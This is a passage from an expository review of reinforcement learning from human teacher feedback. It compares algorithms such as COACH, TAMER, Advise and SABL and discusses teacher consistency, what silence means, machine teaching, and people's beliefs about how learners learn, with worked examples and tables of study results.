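where θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy and α is the learning rate. The probability that the learner takes the action is π(s, a), and the gradient ∇π(s, a) gives the direction in which to change θ so as to raise that probability fastest. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the fact that the learner takes common actions more often and so gets more feedback on them.

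Suppose a dog goes up or right with equal probability, the learning rate is 0.1, and the program turns its preferences into probabilities in the standard way. A treat (f = 1) for going up raises the probability of going up from 50% to 52.5%, a shock lowers it to 47.5%, and no feedback leaves it unchanged. If the dog already goes up 90% of the time, a treat raises this only to about 90.2%.

The "convergent" in the name refers to a mathematical guarantee that if feedback equals the advantage on average, these small changes lead to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve. There may still be a much better policy that the learner can't reach by small improvements. The guarantee also assumes that the teacher knows the learner's exact policy, which MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge would require people to "peer inside" the learner. In practice, people estimate the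 policy by watching the learner, and Ho and colleagues' ability ratings suggest that they can do this roughly.

The proof still holds if the teacher adds the same amount to the feedback on every action in a state, because the additions cancel out on average. A uniform bias towards praise should therefore do no harm in the long run. It might do harm in a short lesson, since the learner could settle on the first action it tried and was praised for.

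Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave suboptimally with all three types of feedback they examined (policy, reward and advantage), including the type it was built for. This does not necessarily contradict the original claim that COACH converges, since it can converge to a local optimum that is a poor policy. Shah and colleagues propose a variant called episodic COACH and prove that it converges for all three types.

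### A reward that undoes a lesson

If a teacher gives smaller rewards as the learner improves, a program that treats rewards as fixed ratings can unlearn a correct action. MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case in which this happens to TAMER. They wanted a wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which the program added up into one large signal. Then they taught it to move forward when it saw the cylinder alone. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They gave it a single reward for this, smaller than the earlier total, and it moved forward.

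Suppose, for example, that with both objects in view, TAMER predicts a rating of 4 for staying and 3 for moving forward. It stays, and the teacher gives a reward of 1, meaning "yes, that's right". Because the reward is lower than predicted, TAMER lowers its prediction for staying, to 2.5 if it moves halfway towards the new rating. Moving forward now has the higher predicted rating, even though the teacher approved of staying. In COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely, and the policy stays the same when the teacher gives no feedback.

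The example shows that unlearning can happen, but not that it is common. A smaller reward causes unlearning only if some other action has a higher predicted rating. The dog in experiment 2b still earned 0.43 for correct steps at the end, so TAMER would have kept choosing those steps as long as the teacher had rated the alternatives lower. The risk is greater when the program generalises between similar situations, as the robot did with the two objects, or when a teacher gives a burst of rewards early and single ones later.

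### How well does COACH do against its rivals?

MacGlashan and colleagues first compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER using simulated teachers. The learner had to cross a grid of 40 tiles without stepping on the forbidden tiles directly between the start and the goal. The researchers ran each combination of program and teacher 99 times.

| Simulated teacher | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
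| Rewards only the goal and punishes forbidden tiles | Learned fastest | Could fail | Poor at first, reasonable with an eligibility trace |
| Also rewards every correct step | Did badly because of positive reward cycles | Slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
| Gives the advantage of each action | Still failed in 14% of runs after 100 attempts | Never improved in 29% of runs | Learned best |

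Each program did best with the feedback it assumes, so the simulation can't show which one suits people. If people use both a comparison and a fixed standard, real feedback lies between the second and third rows. COACH does reasonably well in both rows, which is a better argument for it than coming first in the third.

The researchers then used COACH to train the wheeled robot. The teacher gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. COACH learned all five behaviours they tried, each in under two minutes. Three were simple responses to the ball, such as following it. The other two combined separate lessons. In one, the robot learned to approach the ball and turn away when it got close, then learned the same for the cylinder, so that it went back and forth between them when both were present. In the other, it learned to follow the ball, which the teacher then used to lure it to the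 cylinder. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but neither of the combined ones.

The robot's only teacher was a co-author of the paper, who knew what kind of feedback COACH was designed for and deliberately reduced rewards as the robot improved. TAMER's failure with the lure also has little to do with policy-dependent feedback. That training method required the program to apply a reward to a long series of past actions, which COACH could do through a slowly decaying eligibility trace, but TAMER had no equivalent. The back-and-forth task is more relevant, since TAMER lost some of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder. MacGlashan and colleagues attribute this to TAMER's use of feedback as fixed ratings, but they did not test that explanation separately.

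*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to harder tasks by introducing Deep COACH, which uses a deep neural network for the policy. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020), Deep COACH learned to act in Minecraft from screen pixels. This shows that the update rule also works with a large network, but it doesn't show that people who know nothing about the algorithm teach COACH better than they teach a program that expects fixed ratings.

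To answer that question, a study would need to randomly place independent teachers with one program or the other, and both programs would need to be able to assign credit to equally long stretches of behaviour. The GUIDE study had independent teachers but did not include COACH. In 2021, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* called COACH a potentially better alternative to TAMER, but said it was still unclear how COACH would compare with versions of TAMER that use an actor-critic design or combine human feedback with reward from the task.

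## How consistent are teachers, with themselves and with each other?

A teacher's mistaken response can mislead a learner, however the learner interprets feedback. A teacher's consistency is the probability that a piece of feedback has the correct sign, positive or negative, under the teacher's own target policy. If a teacher's consistency is 0.9, nine out of ten of their responses reward an action they consider correct or punish one they consider wrong, and the tenth does the reverse.

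Researchers can't see the policy in a teacher's head, so they usually compare the feedback with the policy they asked the teacher to teach. Suppose a dog in the garden task steps backwards along the path and the teacher praises it. The praise may be an error, because the teacher misread the step or dragged the slider the wrong way. The teacher's standard may also change, so that they praise any step on the path early in the lesson but punish the same step later. Or the teacher may reward every step on the path throughout the lesson, in which case they are consistent with themselves but teach differently from other people.

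A learner can reduce the effect of a teacher's occasional errors by collecting more feedback. If the teacher's standard changes, the learner has to give old feedback less weight. If teachers differ in their habits, it has to learn how its own teacher responds.

### Types of teacher

Ho and colleagues looked for such differences among the 39 people who judged every step in experiment 1a. They represented each person's feedback as 22 numbers, one for each step except the two that start at the house, and grouped people whose numbers were similar. One group of 15 rewarded correct actions and punished wrong ones. Another group of 16 rewarded any step onto a permitted tile, even if it took the dog away from the house. The other eight people fell into several small groups.

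Most of the 16 had understood the task, since 11 mentioned the house when they described the goal beforehand. If "correct" means a step forwards along the path or out of the garden, their strategy gives the wrong sign for only three of the 22 steps, the ones that go backwards along the path. A teacher who followed the strategy without a mistake would therefore score 86% for consistency.

The groups may not be lasting types. Each person judged each step only once, and some of the 16 may have planned to teach the direction later. This kind of analysis also sorts any set of people into groups, and the researcher decides where to divide them.

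Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, studied when people respond at all. In their task, a dog stands in the middle of the screen, and every two seconds a rat appears from one of 12 points around the edges. The dog chases it away by running to the correct edge. The teacher can reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Loftin and colleagues classified each session by whether the teacher responded to more than half of the correct actions and whether the teacher responded to more than half of the wrong ones.

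| Strategy | Usual response to a correct action | Usual response to a wrong action | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

The table counts sessions, and some people taught more than one dog. The Mechanical Turk column combines versions in which the learner looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. The choice of strategy did not differ significantly between the dog and the robot, or between the snake and the arrow.

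Recruitment probably explains much of the large difference between the two columns. Loftin and colleagues recruited some of the volunteers from online dog-training communities, including one devoted to training by positive reinforcement. Many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and withhold them otherwise. In the first of the two volunteer studies, people with more experience of training dogs were significantly more likely to be reward-focused. But the Mechanical Turk workers also had a reason to respond as much as possible, because they earned a bonus if the learner got 90% of the task right. Their column also leaves out sessions in which the learner got less than half of the task right.

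Teachers mostly kept to one strategy during a session. Loftin and colleagues classified the two halves of each volunteer session separately, and 198 of 227 sessions had the same strategy in both. The most common change, in 12 sessions, was from reward-focused to balanced. They suggest that these teachers began to punish the remaining mistakes once the dog was mostly right. The dog was also making fewer mistakes by then, so one or two punishments could change the classification.

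### How often do teachers make mistakes?

Loftin and colleagues estimated that 8.5% of the volunteers' rewards and punishments had the wrong sign, a consistency of about 0.92. In the Mechanical Turk experiment with the dog and the robot, the estimate was 3.4%, a consistency of about 0.97.

Teachers are likely to do worse in most other tasks, because in this one anyone could see which edge the rat came from, and the dog acted only once every two seconds. Still, one participant reported hitting the wrong buttons, and another had trouble timing rewards and punishments. If a reward for one run arrives during the next, it counts as an error even though the teacher judged both runs correctly. Part of the 8.5% may therefore come from problems with credit assignment.

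The estimate also covers only explicit responses, so it leaves out mistakes where a teacher meant to punish the dog but was too slow.

### Policy shaping

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, built consistency into the learner. Their algorithm, Advise, treats each response as a label, "right" or "wrong", on the action the learner has just taken. It assumes that each label is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of approvals of an action minus the number of disapprovals, and the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, then

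P(action is correct) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Three approvals and one disapproval give Δ = 2. With C = 0.8, the probability that the action is correct is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. With C = 0.6, the same four labels give 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69. At C = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and below 0.5 the learner should infer the opposite of what the teacher signals.

The formula also gives the number of labels a learner needs to be at least 95% sure about an action. The table shows how far one kind of label has to outnumber the other to reach that level, and how many labels that takes on average.

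| Consistency | Lead needed | Average number of labels |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 9.3 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 37 |
| 0.55 | 15 | 136 |

This formula allows several actions in the same state to be correct. Griffith and colleagues assumed instead that the teacher has only one in mind, so approval of one action counts against the others. Suppose three actions have leads of 2, 1 and 0, and C is 0.8. The formula gives them probabilities of 94%, 80% and 50%, whereas Griffith and colleagues' version gives 76%, 19% and 5%, which add up to 100%. Advise then multiplies these figures by the probabilities the learner has estimated from its own experience of the task. If the learner has had little feedback, or the teacher is unreliable, the learner relies on its own experience.

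Advise counts labels separately for every state, which works only if the learner returns to the same states often. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) replaced the counts with a neural network that generalises from the labels, and tested it in simulation.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) point out that a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. If a teacher wrongly believes that an action is good, ten approvals are no better evidence than one, but the formula gives a probability close to 1 that the action is good.

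Teachers cause a similar problem when they change their standards. If a teacher approves of a clumsy action five times early in the lesson and disapproves of it later, the learner needs six disapprovals before it rates the action as more likely wrong than right. The teacher may have meant every response, but only about half of them would count as correct when compared with a single target policy.

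### Accuracy or frequency?

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using simulated teachers whose consistency and frequency they could set exactly. The table shows how much the teachers' labels improved the learner's total score over 300 games, compared with learning without them. A value of 1 is the maximum possible score.

| Simulated teacher | Pac-Man | Frogger |
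|---|---:|---:|
| Labels every action, always correctly | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Labels 10% of actions, always correctly | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Labels 50% of actions, 80% correctly | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Labels every action, 55% correctly | −0.01 | 0.02 |

Occasional labels that were always correct helped more than constant labels that were barely better than chance. When labels were correct, how often they were given still mattered a great deal, as the first two rows show.

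The learner had the true value of C, which protected it from the worst teacher. In Pac-Man, a method that turned the same unreliable labels into extra reward scored −0.47. But Griffith and colleagues had chosen that method's settings for a perfect teacher, and they note that other settings might have done better.

Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, found an even stronger effect of consistency, again with simulated teachers. A program that had already learned to clean a table told a second program which of seven actions to take next. When the first program gave advice on a quarter of the steps and 75% of the advice was correct, the second did not do significantly better than without advice. When 95% was correct, it did about as well as with perfect advice. Giving advice more often made little difference, and slightly lowered the second program's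 reward when 75% of the advice was correct.

The effect is steep partly because Cruz and colleagues' pupil had no estimate of C. It carried out the advice it accepted, and a wrong action, such as trying to pick up an object while already holding another, could end the attempt with a penalty. When the advice was poor, pupils that followed only a quarter of it did better than those that followed more. The result therefore applies best to learners that act on each instruction at once, and less to those that weigh labels against each other.

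Cruz and colleagues also compared programs as teachers. Pupils learned faster from a program that had explored both possible routes than from the one that had earned the most reward in its own training. The latter had nearly always taken the same short route, so it could give little useful advice to a pupil anywhere else. A single value of C would hide this difference because it averages over situations the teacher knows well and those it doesn't.

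In practice, nobody knows a teacher's C in advance. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, had the learner estimate it by comparing the teacher's labels with its own experience. Suppose the teacher has approved an action eight times and disapproved of it twice, and the learner is 90% sure the action is right. The learner estimates C as (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2)/10, or 0.74. It uses this estimate to revise its confidence that the action is right, repeats the calculation, and then averages over the situations it meets.

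Yamagata and colleagues had a learner estimate the consistency of eight simulated teachers, whose true values ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. The estimates converged on the true values, and the learner did better than one that assumed 0.8 for every teacher. In separate tests with one teacher at a time, a teacher with a consistency of 0.2 was about as useful as one with 0.8, because the learner could reverse the labels. When the learner wrongly assumed a value of 0.8, it did much worse.

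With people, this method would measure how well labels agree with the game's score, which is slightly different from consistency. It would rate a teacher as unreliable for wanting Pac-Man to play with style, even if that means scoring fewer points. The learner would then discount or even reverse feedback that the teacher had given carefully.

### What silence means

Policy shaping ignores actions that get no response, so it loses information when the teacher rewards good actions and stays silent after bad ones. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* introduced two algorithms that also use silence, and Loftin and colleagues later tested both.

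Their model, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), describes a teacher with three numbers. The error rate, ε, is the probability that the teacher misjudges an action. The other two are the probability that the teacher withholds a reward after judging an action correct, μ+, and the probability that the teacher withholds punishment after judging it wrong, μ−. The probability of silence is then

P(silence | correct action) = (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−

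P(silence | wrong action) = εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

A teacher who misjudges 10% of actions, withholds reward 10% of the time and withholds punishment 70% of the time gives no feedback after a correct action with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.16. After a wrong action, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.64.

| Response | After a correct action | After a wrong action | Evidence about the action |
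|---|---:|---:|---|
| Reward | 81% | 9% | 9 to 1 that it was correct |
| Punishment | 3% | 27% | 9 to 1 that it was wrong |
| Silence | 16% | 64% | 4 to 1 that it was wrong |

Two silences from this teacher after the same action are 16-to-1 evidence against it, which is stronger than the evidence from one punishment. If the teacher instead withheld reward 70% of the time and punishment 10% of the time, silence would be evidence that the action was correct. If μ+ and μ− are equal, silence carries no information, and SABL weighs rewards and punishments as Advise weighs its labels, with C equal to 1 − ε.

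How the learner should respond to silence also depends on how likely the action was to be correct beforehand. If that probability was 90%, silence from this teacher lowers it to 69%, so the learner should still take the action.

The drawback of SABL is that someone has to specify the teacher's strategy beforehand, and Loftin and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can do serious damage. Their other algorithm, I-SABL, infers the strategy. If rewards and punishments have already shown which edge the dog should run to in some situations, I-SABL can check whether the teacher tends to stay silent there after correct runs or after wrong ones. It then gives each possible action a score of

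α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

where α and β are weights that it calculates from the whole session. For a reward-focused teacher, β is negative, so each silence lowers the action's score.

### Tests with human teachers

In the first volunteer study, Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with two programs that treat feedback as numerical reward. One ignores silence, as TAMER does, and the other counts it as a reward of zero, as Cobot did. Of the 126 participants, 71 finished training at least one dog. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, and the other two learned it in 17% and 19%.

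This result supports treating feedback as evidence about the correct action, but it doesn't show that silence is useful. Loftin and colleagues had set SABL to assume a balanced teacher, so it ignored silence, as the other programs did. Its advantage must come from other differences. For example, SABL used only the last response to each action, so a teacher could correct a mistaken response at once, whereas the other programs added up all the responses.

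The second study tested the use of silence directly by comparing I-SABL with SABL. Of its 43 participants, 26 finished training at least one dog. The two programs got half or three-quarters of the task right about equally quickly, but I-SABL learned the whole task in significantly fewer steps (p = 0.01). This is expected, because I-SABL needs some rewards and punishments before it can work out the teacher's strategy. However, about three-quarters of the sessions in this study began with a reward-focused teacher, and silence would have helped much less with the Mechanical Turk workers, most of whom both rewarded and punished.

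Cederborg and colleagues tested policy shaping with 26 volunteers. The volunteers watched recordings of Pac-Man games played by the experimenters, rather than teaching a live learner, and pressed one key for a good action and another for a bad one. On average, they left 30% of the actions unlabeled. The researchers then trained a Q-learner on each person's labels, with an assumed C of 0.7, and measured its average score over 1,000 games. They did the same with a simulated teacher programmed with one way of winning.

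| Source of the labels | Score on board 2 | Score on board 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, not told what silence means | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The people did better than the simulated teacher, which surprised the researchers. The simulated teacher was perfectly consistent with its own policy but gave negative feedback on every other way of winning, whereas people recognised several good strategies. A teacher's usefulness therefore depends on which actions the teacher approves of, as well as on consistency. A method that assumes only one correct action in each state could treat a teacher's approval of other good actions as error. Cederborg and colleagues used the version of the formula that allows several correct actions.

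The simulated teacher also gave no feedback on actions it hadn't encountered in its own training, so people may have had the further advantage of giving more feedback. The reported margins of error are probably too narrow, because Cederborg and colleagues ran the learner 30 times on each person's labels and counted 780 results from only 26 people.

People's silences were most useful when the learner counted them as approval, even when the researchers had told the teachers that silence would mean "bad". This seems to contradict Loftin and colleagues, whose reward-focused teachers stayed silent after mistakes. But the recorded games were much better than random play. When Cederborg and colleagues labelled every action in them "good", with no teacher, the learner did better than when they labelled every action "bad". A silent teacher may therefore have had doubts about an action that was still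 better than those the learner had yet to try. Cederborg and colleagues say they would need games of varying quality to find out what people mean by silence.

Each volunteer in the experiment judged the same games twice, the second time with the picture mirrored left to right so that they would not recognise the games. Comparing the two sets of labels would have shown how often people contradict themselves if the instructions had stayed the same. But the researchers changed the instructions in between, so a different answer could reflect either the new instructions or the volunteer's inconsistency.

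### Does the strength of a response add anything?

Policy shaping and SABL both reduce feedback to approval, disapproval or silence. Loftin and colleagues doubt that stronger feedback always means a better action, since it may also reflect frustration or the teacher's opinion of the learner as a whole. They suggest that a program could instead treat strength as a sign of certainty. Ho and colleagues' action-signalling learner does this, counting a treat as stronger evidence of a correct action than praise.

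People may use few of the values on a scale. The slider in experiment 1a was continuous, but 79% of responses lay within 0.05 of one of its five marked points, compared with about 20% if people had spread their responses evenly. They used the slider much like a row of five buttons, probably because each mark stood for something specific one could do to a dog. An unlabelled slider might lead people to make finer distinctions, but a researcher would need repeated ratings of the same action to tell these distinctions from noise.

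### Evaluating an action or recommending one

A teacher can recommend the learner's next action instead of judging its last one. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* compared both methods in the two-hill Mountain Car task. Ten students judged the car's last action, and another ten told it to accelerate left or right. Each had half a second per step to respond. The best rule is known to be accelerating in the direction the car is already moving, so the researchers could score every response.

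Recommendations were almost twice as accurate as evaluations, and their accuracy varied less from person to person. Since recommendations can't be more than 100% accurate, evaluations can't have been right much more than half the time. That accuracy is close to the level at which labels carry no information, and far below the 0.92 and 0.97 in Loftin and colleagues' task.

The researchers suspect that delay explains much of the gap. The best direction usually stays the same from one step to the next, so a recommendation that arrives a step late is probably still correct. But an untrained car often changes its action, so a late evaluation gets applied to a different action from the one the teacher was judging. The errors fit this explanation: recommendations were least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes, while the accuracy of evaluations varied without an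 obvious pattern. If the explanation is right, these teachers were more consistent than they appear, and a program that allowed for the delay could recover much of what they meant.

Teachers' generosity may also have made their evaluations less accurate. On average, 66% of the evaluations were positive, although a car that chooses at random takes the best of its three actions only about a third of the time.

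People who gave recommendations also responded on more than twice as many steps (p = 0.037) and on almost twice the share of available steps (p = 0.11). The second difference is weak evidence, and the researchers counted it as significant because they had set the threshold at 0.1146, exactly the p-value of another of their results. The difference in accuracy is much larger relative to the variation between people, and its significance does not depend on that threshold.

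A recommendation also gives the learner more information than an evaluation. With four possible actions, a correct recommendation identifies the right one, whereas correctly calling an action wrong still leaves three. The paper cites Griffith and colleagues' simulations as evidence that learners learn faster from recommendations, and says the Advise algorithm asks for them. But Griffith and colleagues describe a teacher who evaluates the action the learner has just taken. Their simulations compare different ways of using the same evaluations, so they don't show that recommendations are better.

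A teacher who evaluates actions can recognise a good one without knowing beforehand what it should be. The Mountain Car task could not show this advantage, because the researchers explained the solution to all 20 students before they began.

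## What do teachers assume about how the learner learns?

A teacher who knows the right answer and never presses the wrong button can still teach badly if they misjudge how their feedback affects the learner. Someone who knew the exact learning rule could predict the effect of every possible reward and choose the sequence that reaches the target policy soonest. People can't do this in their heads, but a computer can, and researchers can compare human teachers with its solution.

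Machine teaching is the study of this optimisation problem. A machine learning program starts with data and looks for a model that fits them, whereas a machine teacher starts with the model and looks for the smallest set of data that will lead a particular learner to it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) gives the example of a learner that has to find a cut-off point on a line from examples labelled as above or below it. The learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples to get its error down to 0.001. If it can choose its own examples, it needs about ten, because each one can halve the remaining range. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two, one just below it and one just above. Researchers call this minimum number of examples the teaching dimension.

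### One punishment, two learning rates

Chuang and colleagues applied machine teaching to reward and punishment, with Q-learners as pupils. Written as a formula, a Q-learner's update after each step is:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × best Q in the next state)

Here r is the teacher's feedback, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose a dog considers only immediate reward (γ = 0), and going left and going right from a certain tile both start with a value of 0. It goes left and gets a treat worth 1. The next time it is on that tile, it goes left again and gets a punishment of −0.5.

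| | Learning rate 0.9 | Learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Value of left after the treat | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Value of left after the punishment | 0.1 × 0.90 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.36 | 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.04 |
| Next choice | Right | Left |

The punishment appears to work at once on the first dog and to have no effect on the second. The gap widens as the dogs get more treats. After ten, one such punishment still changes the fast learner's behaviour, but the slow learner needs eight. A teacher who doesn't know the learning rate could easily conclude that the slow dog is ignoring them.

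### Teaching a dog to go home from anywhere

In Chuang and colleagues' task, a dog moves along a row of four tiles with the door to its home at the right-hand end. It starts on the tile beside the door, and the teacher has to make it prefer going right on all four tiles. Giving the obvious feedback, a reward for going in, stalls the teaching because the dog reappears on the same tile and goes in again. The dog moves at random on 10% of its steps, and half of those go right, so it would move away from the door only about once in 20 steps. The teacher therefore has to encourage the dog to walk away from home first, then encourage it to go right once it reaches the far end.

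To find the best way to do this, the researchers treated teaching as a reinforcement-learning problem. The teacher's state is the dog's latest move and all its current values, the teacher's action is the size of the reward, and the teacher receives a penalty of 1 for each step until the dog has learned the target policy. They trained TD3, a standard deep-learning algorithm, on 5,000 simulated lessons. In the resulting strategy, the teacher leads the dog to the far end with the smallest rewards and punishments that work, so that there is little to undo, and then teaches it to go right. In 1,000 test lessons, the strategy always succeeded and took 11 steps on average. Since TD3 only approximates the optimum, a slightly better strategy may exist.

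Chuang and colleagues also proved that an ideal teacher needs the same number of steps for every learner in the study, as long as the learners start with the same preferences. A teacher who can choose any number as a reward can move an action to any place in the dog's order of preference with a single response, so the learning rate and discount factor don't affect the number of steps.

The type of learner does make a difference to people. The analysis covers 749 participants, who each taught three virtual dogs of one type, using a slider to give rewards from −1 to 1, with at most 40 steps per dog. All saw a "brain scanner" that showed the dog's values as arrows and which way it planned to go from each tile. For about half, the display also changed as they moved the slider, so they could preview the effect of a reward before giving it.

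| Learner | Success without preview | Success with preview | Steps without preview | Steps with preview |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Q-learner, discount factor 0 | 47% | 51% | 22.3 | 20.9 |
| Q-learner, discount factor 0.1 | 47% | 47% | 22.5 | 21.3 |
| Q-learner, discount factor 0.45 | 35% | 37% | 23.8 | 21.5 |
| Q-learner, discount factor 0.9 | 25% | 22% | 25.2 | 22.0 |
| Action-signalling, adds up feedback | 33% | 30% | 24.3 | 20.6 |
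| Action-signalling, averages feedback | 26% | 27% | 21.2 | 21.8 |
| Ideal teacher, any learner | | 100% | | 11 |

The step counts cover successful lessons only. At best, people taught about half of their dogs, in about twice the ideal number of steps.

These figures probably understate how well people taught. The researchers excluded 203 dogs for learning too quickly, but eleven steps is an average, so even an ideal teacher will sometimes finish sooner by luck. Counting those dogs as successes would raise the overall success rate from about 35% to 41%. In the 2021 conference version, Chuang and colleagues analysed 305 teachers and kept all three dogs for each. Success ranged from 28% with a discount factor of 0.9 to 56% with a discount factor of 0, and successful lessons took 17 to 19 steps. These results apparently come from the same experiment, because the five corresponding preview groups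 in the first version also add up to 305 people, and the new percentages fit the same group sizes.

### Does an easy pupil match people's assumptions?

Chuang and colleagues conclude that people expect a short-sighted learner. They argue that because an ideal teacher does equally well with every dog, differences between human results must come from a mismatch between the dog and what people believe about it. That doesn't follow, because dogs that are equally easy for an ideal teacher can differ in how much a teacher's mistakes impair their learning.

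Suppose the teacher gives a full reward when the dog leaves the tile beside the door and another when it turns back towards home. The dog then leaves again, and this time the teacher gives the strongest punishment the slider allows. With a learning rate of 0.9 and a discount factor of 0, the value of leaving drops to −0.81, and the dog goes home next time. If the discount factor is 0.9 instead, the value of leaving is still +0.51, because it leads to a tile where the dog expects another reward. An ideal teacher avoids this problem by giving tiny rewards from the start. A person might know that the dog looks ahead but be unable to do the calculation.

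The first version of the paper says that people teach best when the learning rate is high, but all its Q-learners had a rate of 0.9, so the experiment didn't compare fast learners with slow ones. The conference version says that varying the rate would have been pointless, because learners with different rates end up with the same policy after the same feedback. This is true of the learner that adds up feedback, but not of a Q-learner, as the treat and the punishment above show.

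The table offers some indirect evidence, however. The learner that averages feedback is equivalent to a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0 and a learning rate that falls from 1 to 1/2, then 1/3 and so on. It gives old feedback as much weight as new, whereas the Q-learner in the first row gives the newest response 90% of the weight. People succeeded with the averaging learner about a quarter of the time and with the Q-learner about half the time. A learner that forgets quickly seems easier to teach, at least when the teacher has to undo an earlier lesson.

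The same point may explain why these results conflict with those of Ho and colleagues, whose teachers did better with action-signalling learners. Teachers in the garden task never had to reward a wrong step, but here they do. An action-signalling learner treats that reward as evidence that walking away from home is correct, and it needs at least as much opposing evidence to reverse that conclusion. The result is therefore compatible with the view that people use rewards as messages, but it shows that a learner that treats every message as true is poorly suited to a task in which the teacher has to send misleading ones.

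### Looking inside the learner

The preview had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.42), but it shortened successful lessons by one to four steps for five of the six learners. The study can't show whether the brain scanner helped, because every participant had it. The result does suggest that people's main difficulty was not a lack of information about the next update. The preview shows what one reward will do, but the task requires a plan of a dozen steps, and the first half of that plan looks like bad teaching.

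People changed their feedback as the dog learned. Chuang and colleagues shuffled the order of each participant's responses to each step and gave the shuffled responses to 1,000 simulated dogs. None of the dogs learned the task, so the order of the feedback mattered. It is surprising that they all failed, though, because shuffling doesn't alter the feedback of someone who always punishes going left. Some simulated dogs should have learned the task by luck.

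### What people infer when they only watch

Hilpert and colleagues asked people directly about their beliefs, rather than inferring them from how well they taught. Before surveying 34 people, they had nine people think aloud while watching videos of a Q-learner finding its way across a frozen lake. The researchers identified four recurring themes in the resulting 264 statements: the learner's goals, what it knows, how it makes decisions and how it learns.

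In the interviews, the learner looked like an elf and one question was about what was going on in its "brain", which may have encouraged people to think of it as human. For the survey, the researchers therefore replaced it with two robots and reworded the questions. One robot, controlled by a Q-learner, had to clean up two patches of dirt and leave the room without breaking any vases. The other, an arm that used a neural network, had to push a box of medicine across a table. Participants first read a simple introduction to reinforcement learning and a description of each robot's rewards. After each of the six clips, they estimated how much of the task the robot had learned and answered an open question on each theme, which gave 816 answers.

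| Theme | What participants inferred, with number of mentions |
|---|---|
| Goals | Completing the task (276), doing it quickly, accurately or safely (55), learning about the surroundings (13), no goal (4) |
| Knowledge | The surroundings (89), the aims of the task and the consequences of actions (86), how to carry it out (78), a lack of knowledge (43) |
| Decisions | Based on expected results (90), based on experience (65), undirected (49), no decisions (28) |
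| Learning | From feedback (81), by exploring (59), by reasoning (27), no learning (12) |

Participants' estimates of progress closely followed the robots' actual progress, much as teachers of the scripted dog could tell how able it was. The evidence for the four themes is weaker than the researchers suggest. They named each theme in the questionnaire, so they were almost certain to get statements about all four. One investigator did most of the coding, and the researchers recommend measuring agreement between independent coders in a replication.

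In their answers about decisions, participants most often described a robot that chose actions for their expected results, sometimes by calculating a route or weighing up outcomes. That is a far-sighted learner, which seems to contradict Chuang and colleagues' finding that people taught the short-sighted dog best. The two findings are compatible if people expect a learner to think ahead about the task but not about the teacher's future praise.

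Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, re-examined these answers for mistakes. They found that people often took exploration for aimlessness or a failure to learn, overlooked gradual improvement, and thought the robot had its priorities wrong. One participant wrote that the robot "didn't learn anything". These mistakes are understandable, because a Q-learner can make progress without any visible change in behaviour. With the settings the researchers used in a simulation of the cleaning task (a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95), reaching the exit for the first time earns a reward of 1 and raises only the value of the final step, from 0 to 0.1. The next time the robot takes the same route, the value of the step before that rises to 0.0095. The robot may need to reach the exit many more times before its first few moves look any better.

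A teacher who mistakes this for failure might tell the robot to try something else just as it is starting to learn. It is unclear how often people make this mistake, since only 12 answers in the original survey said outright that the robot wasn't learning, and some of those may have been right about the clip. To count errors, researchers would need to compare each statement with the robot's values at that moment.

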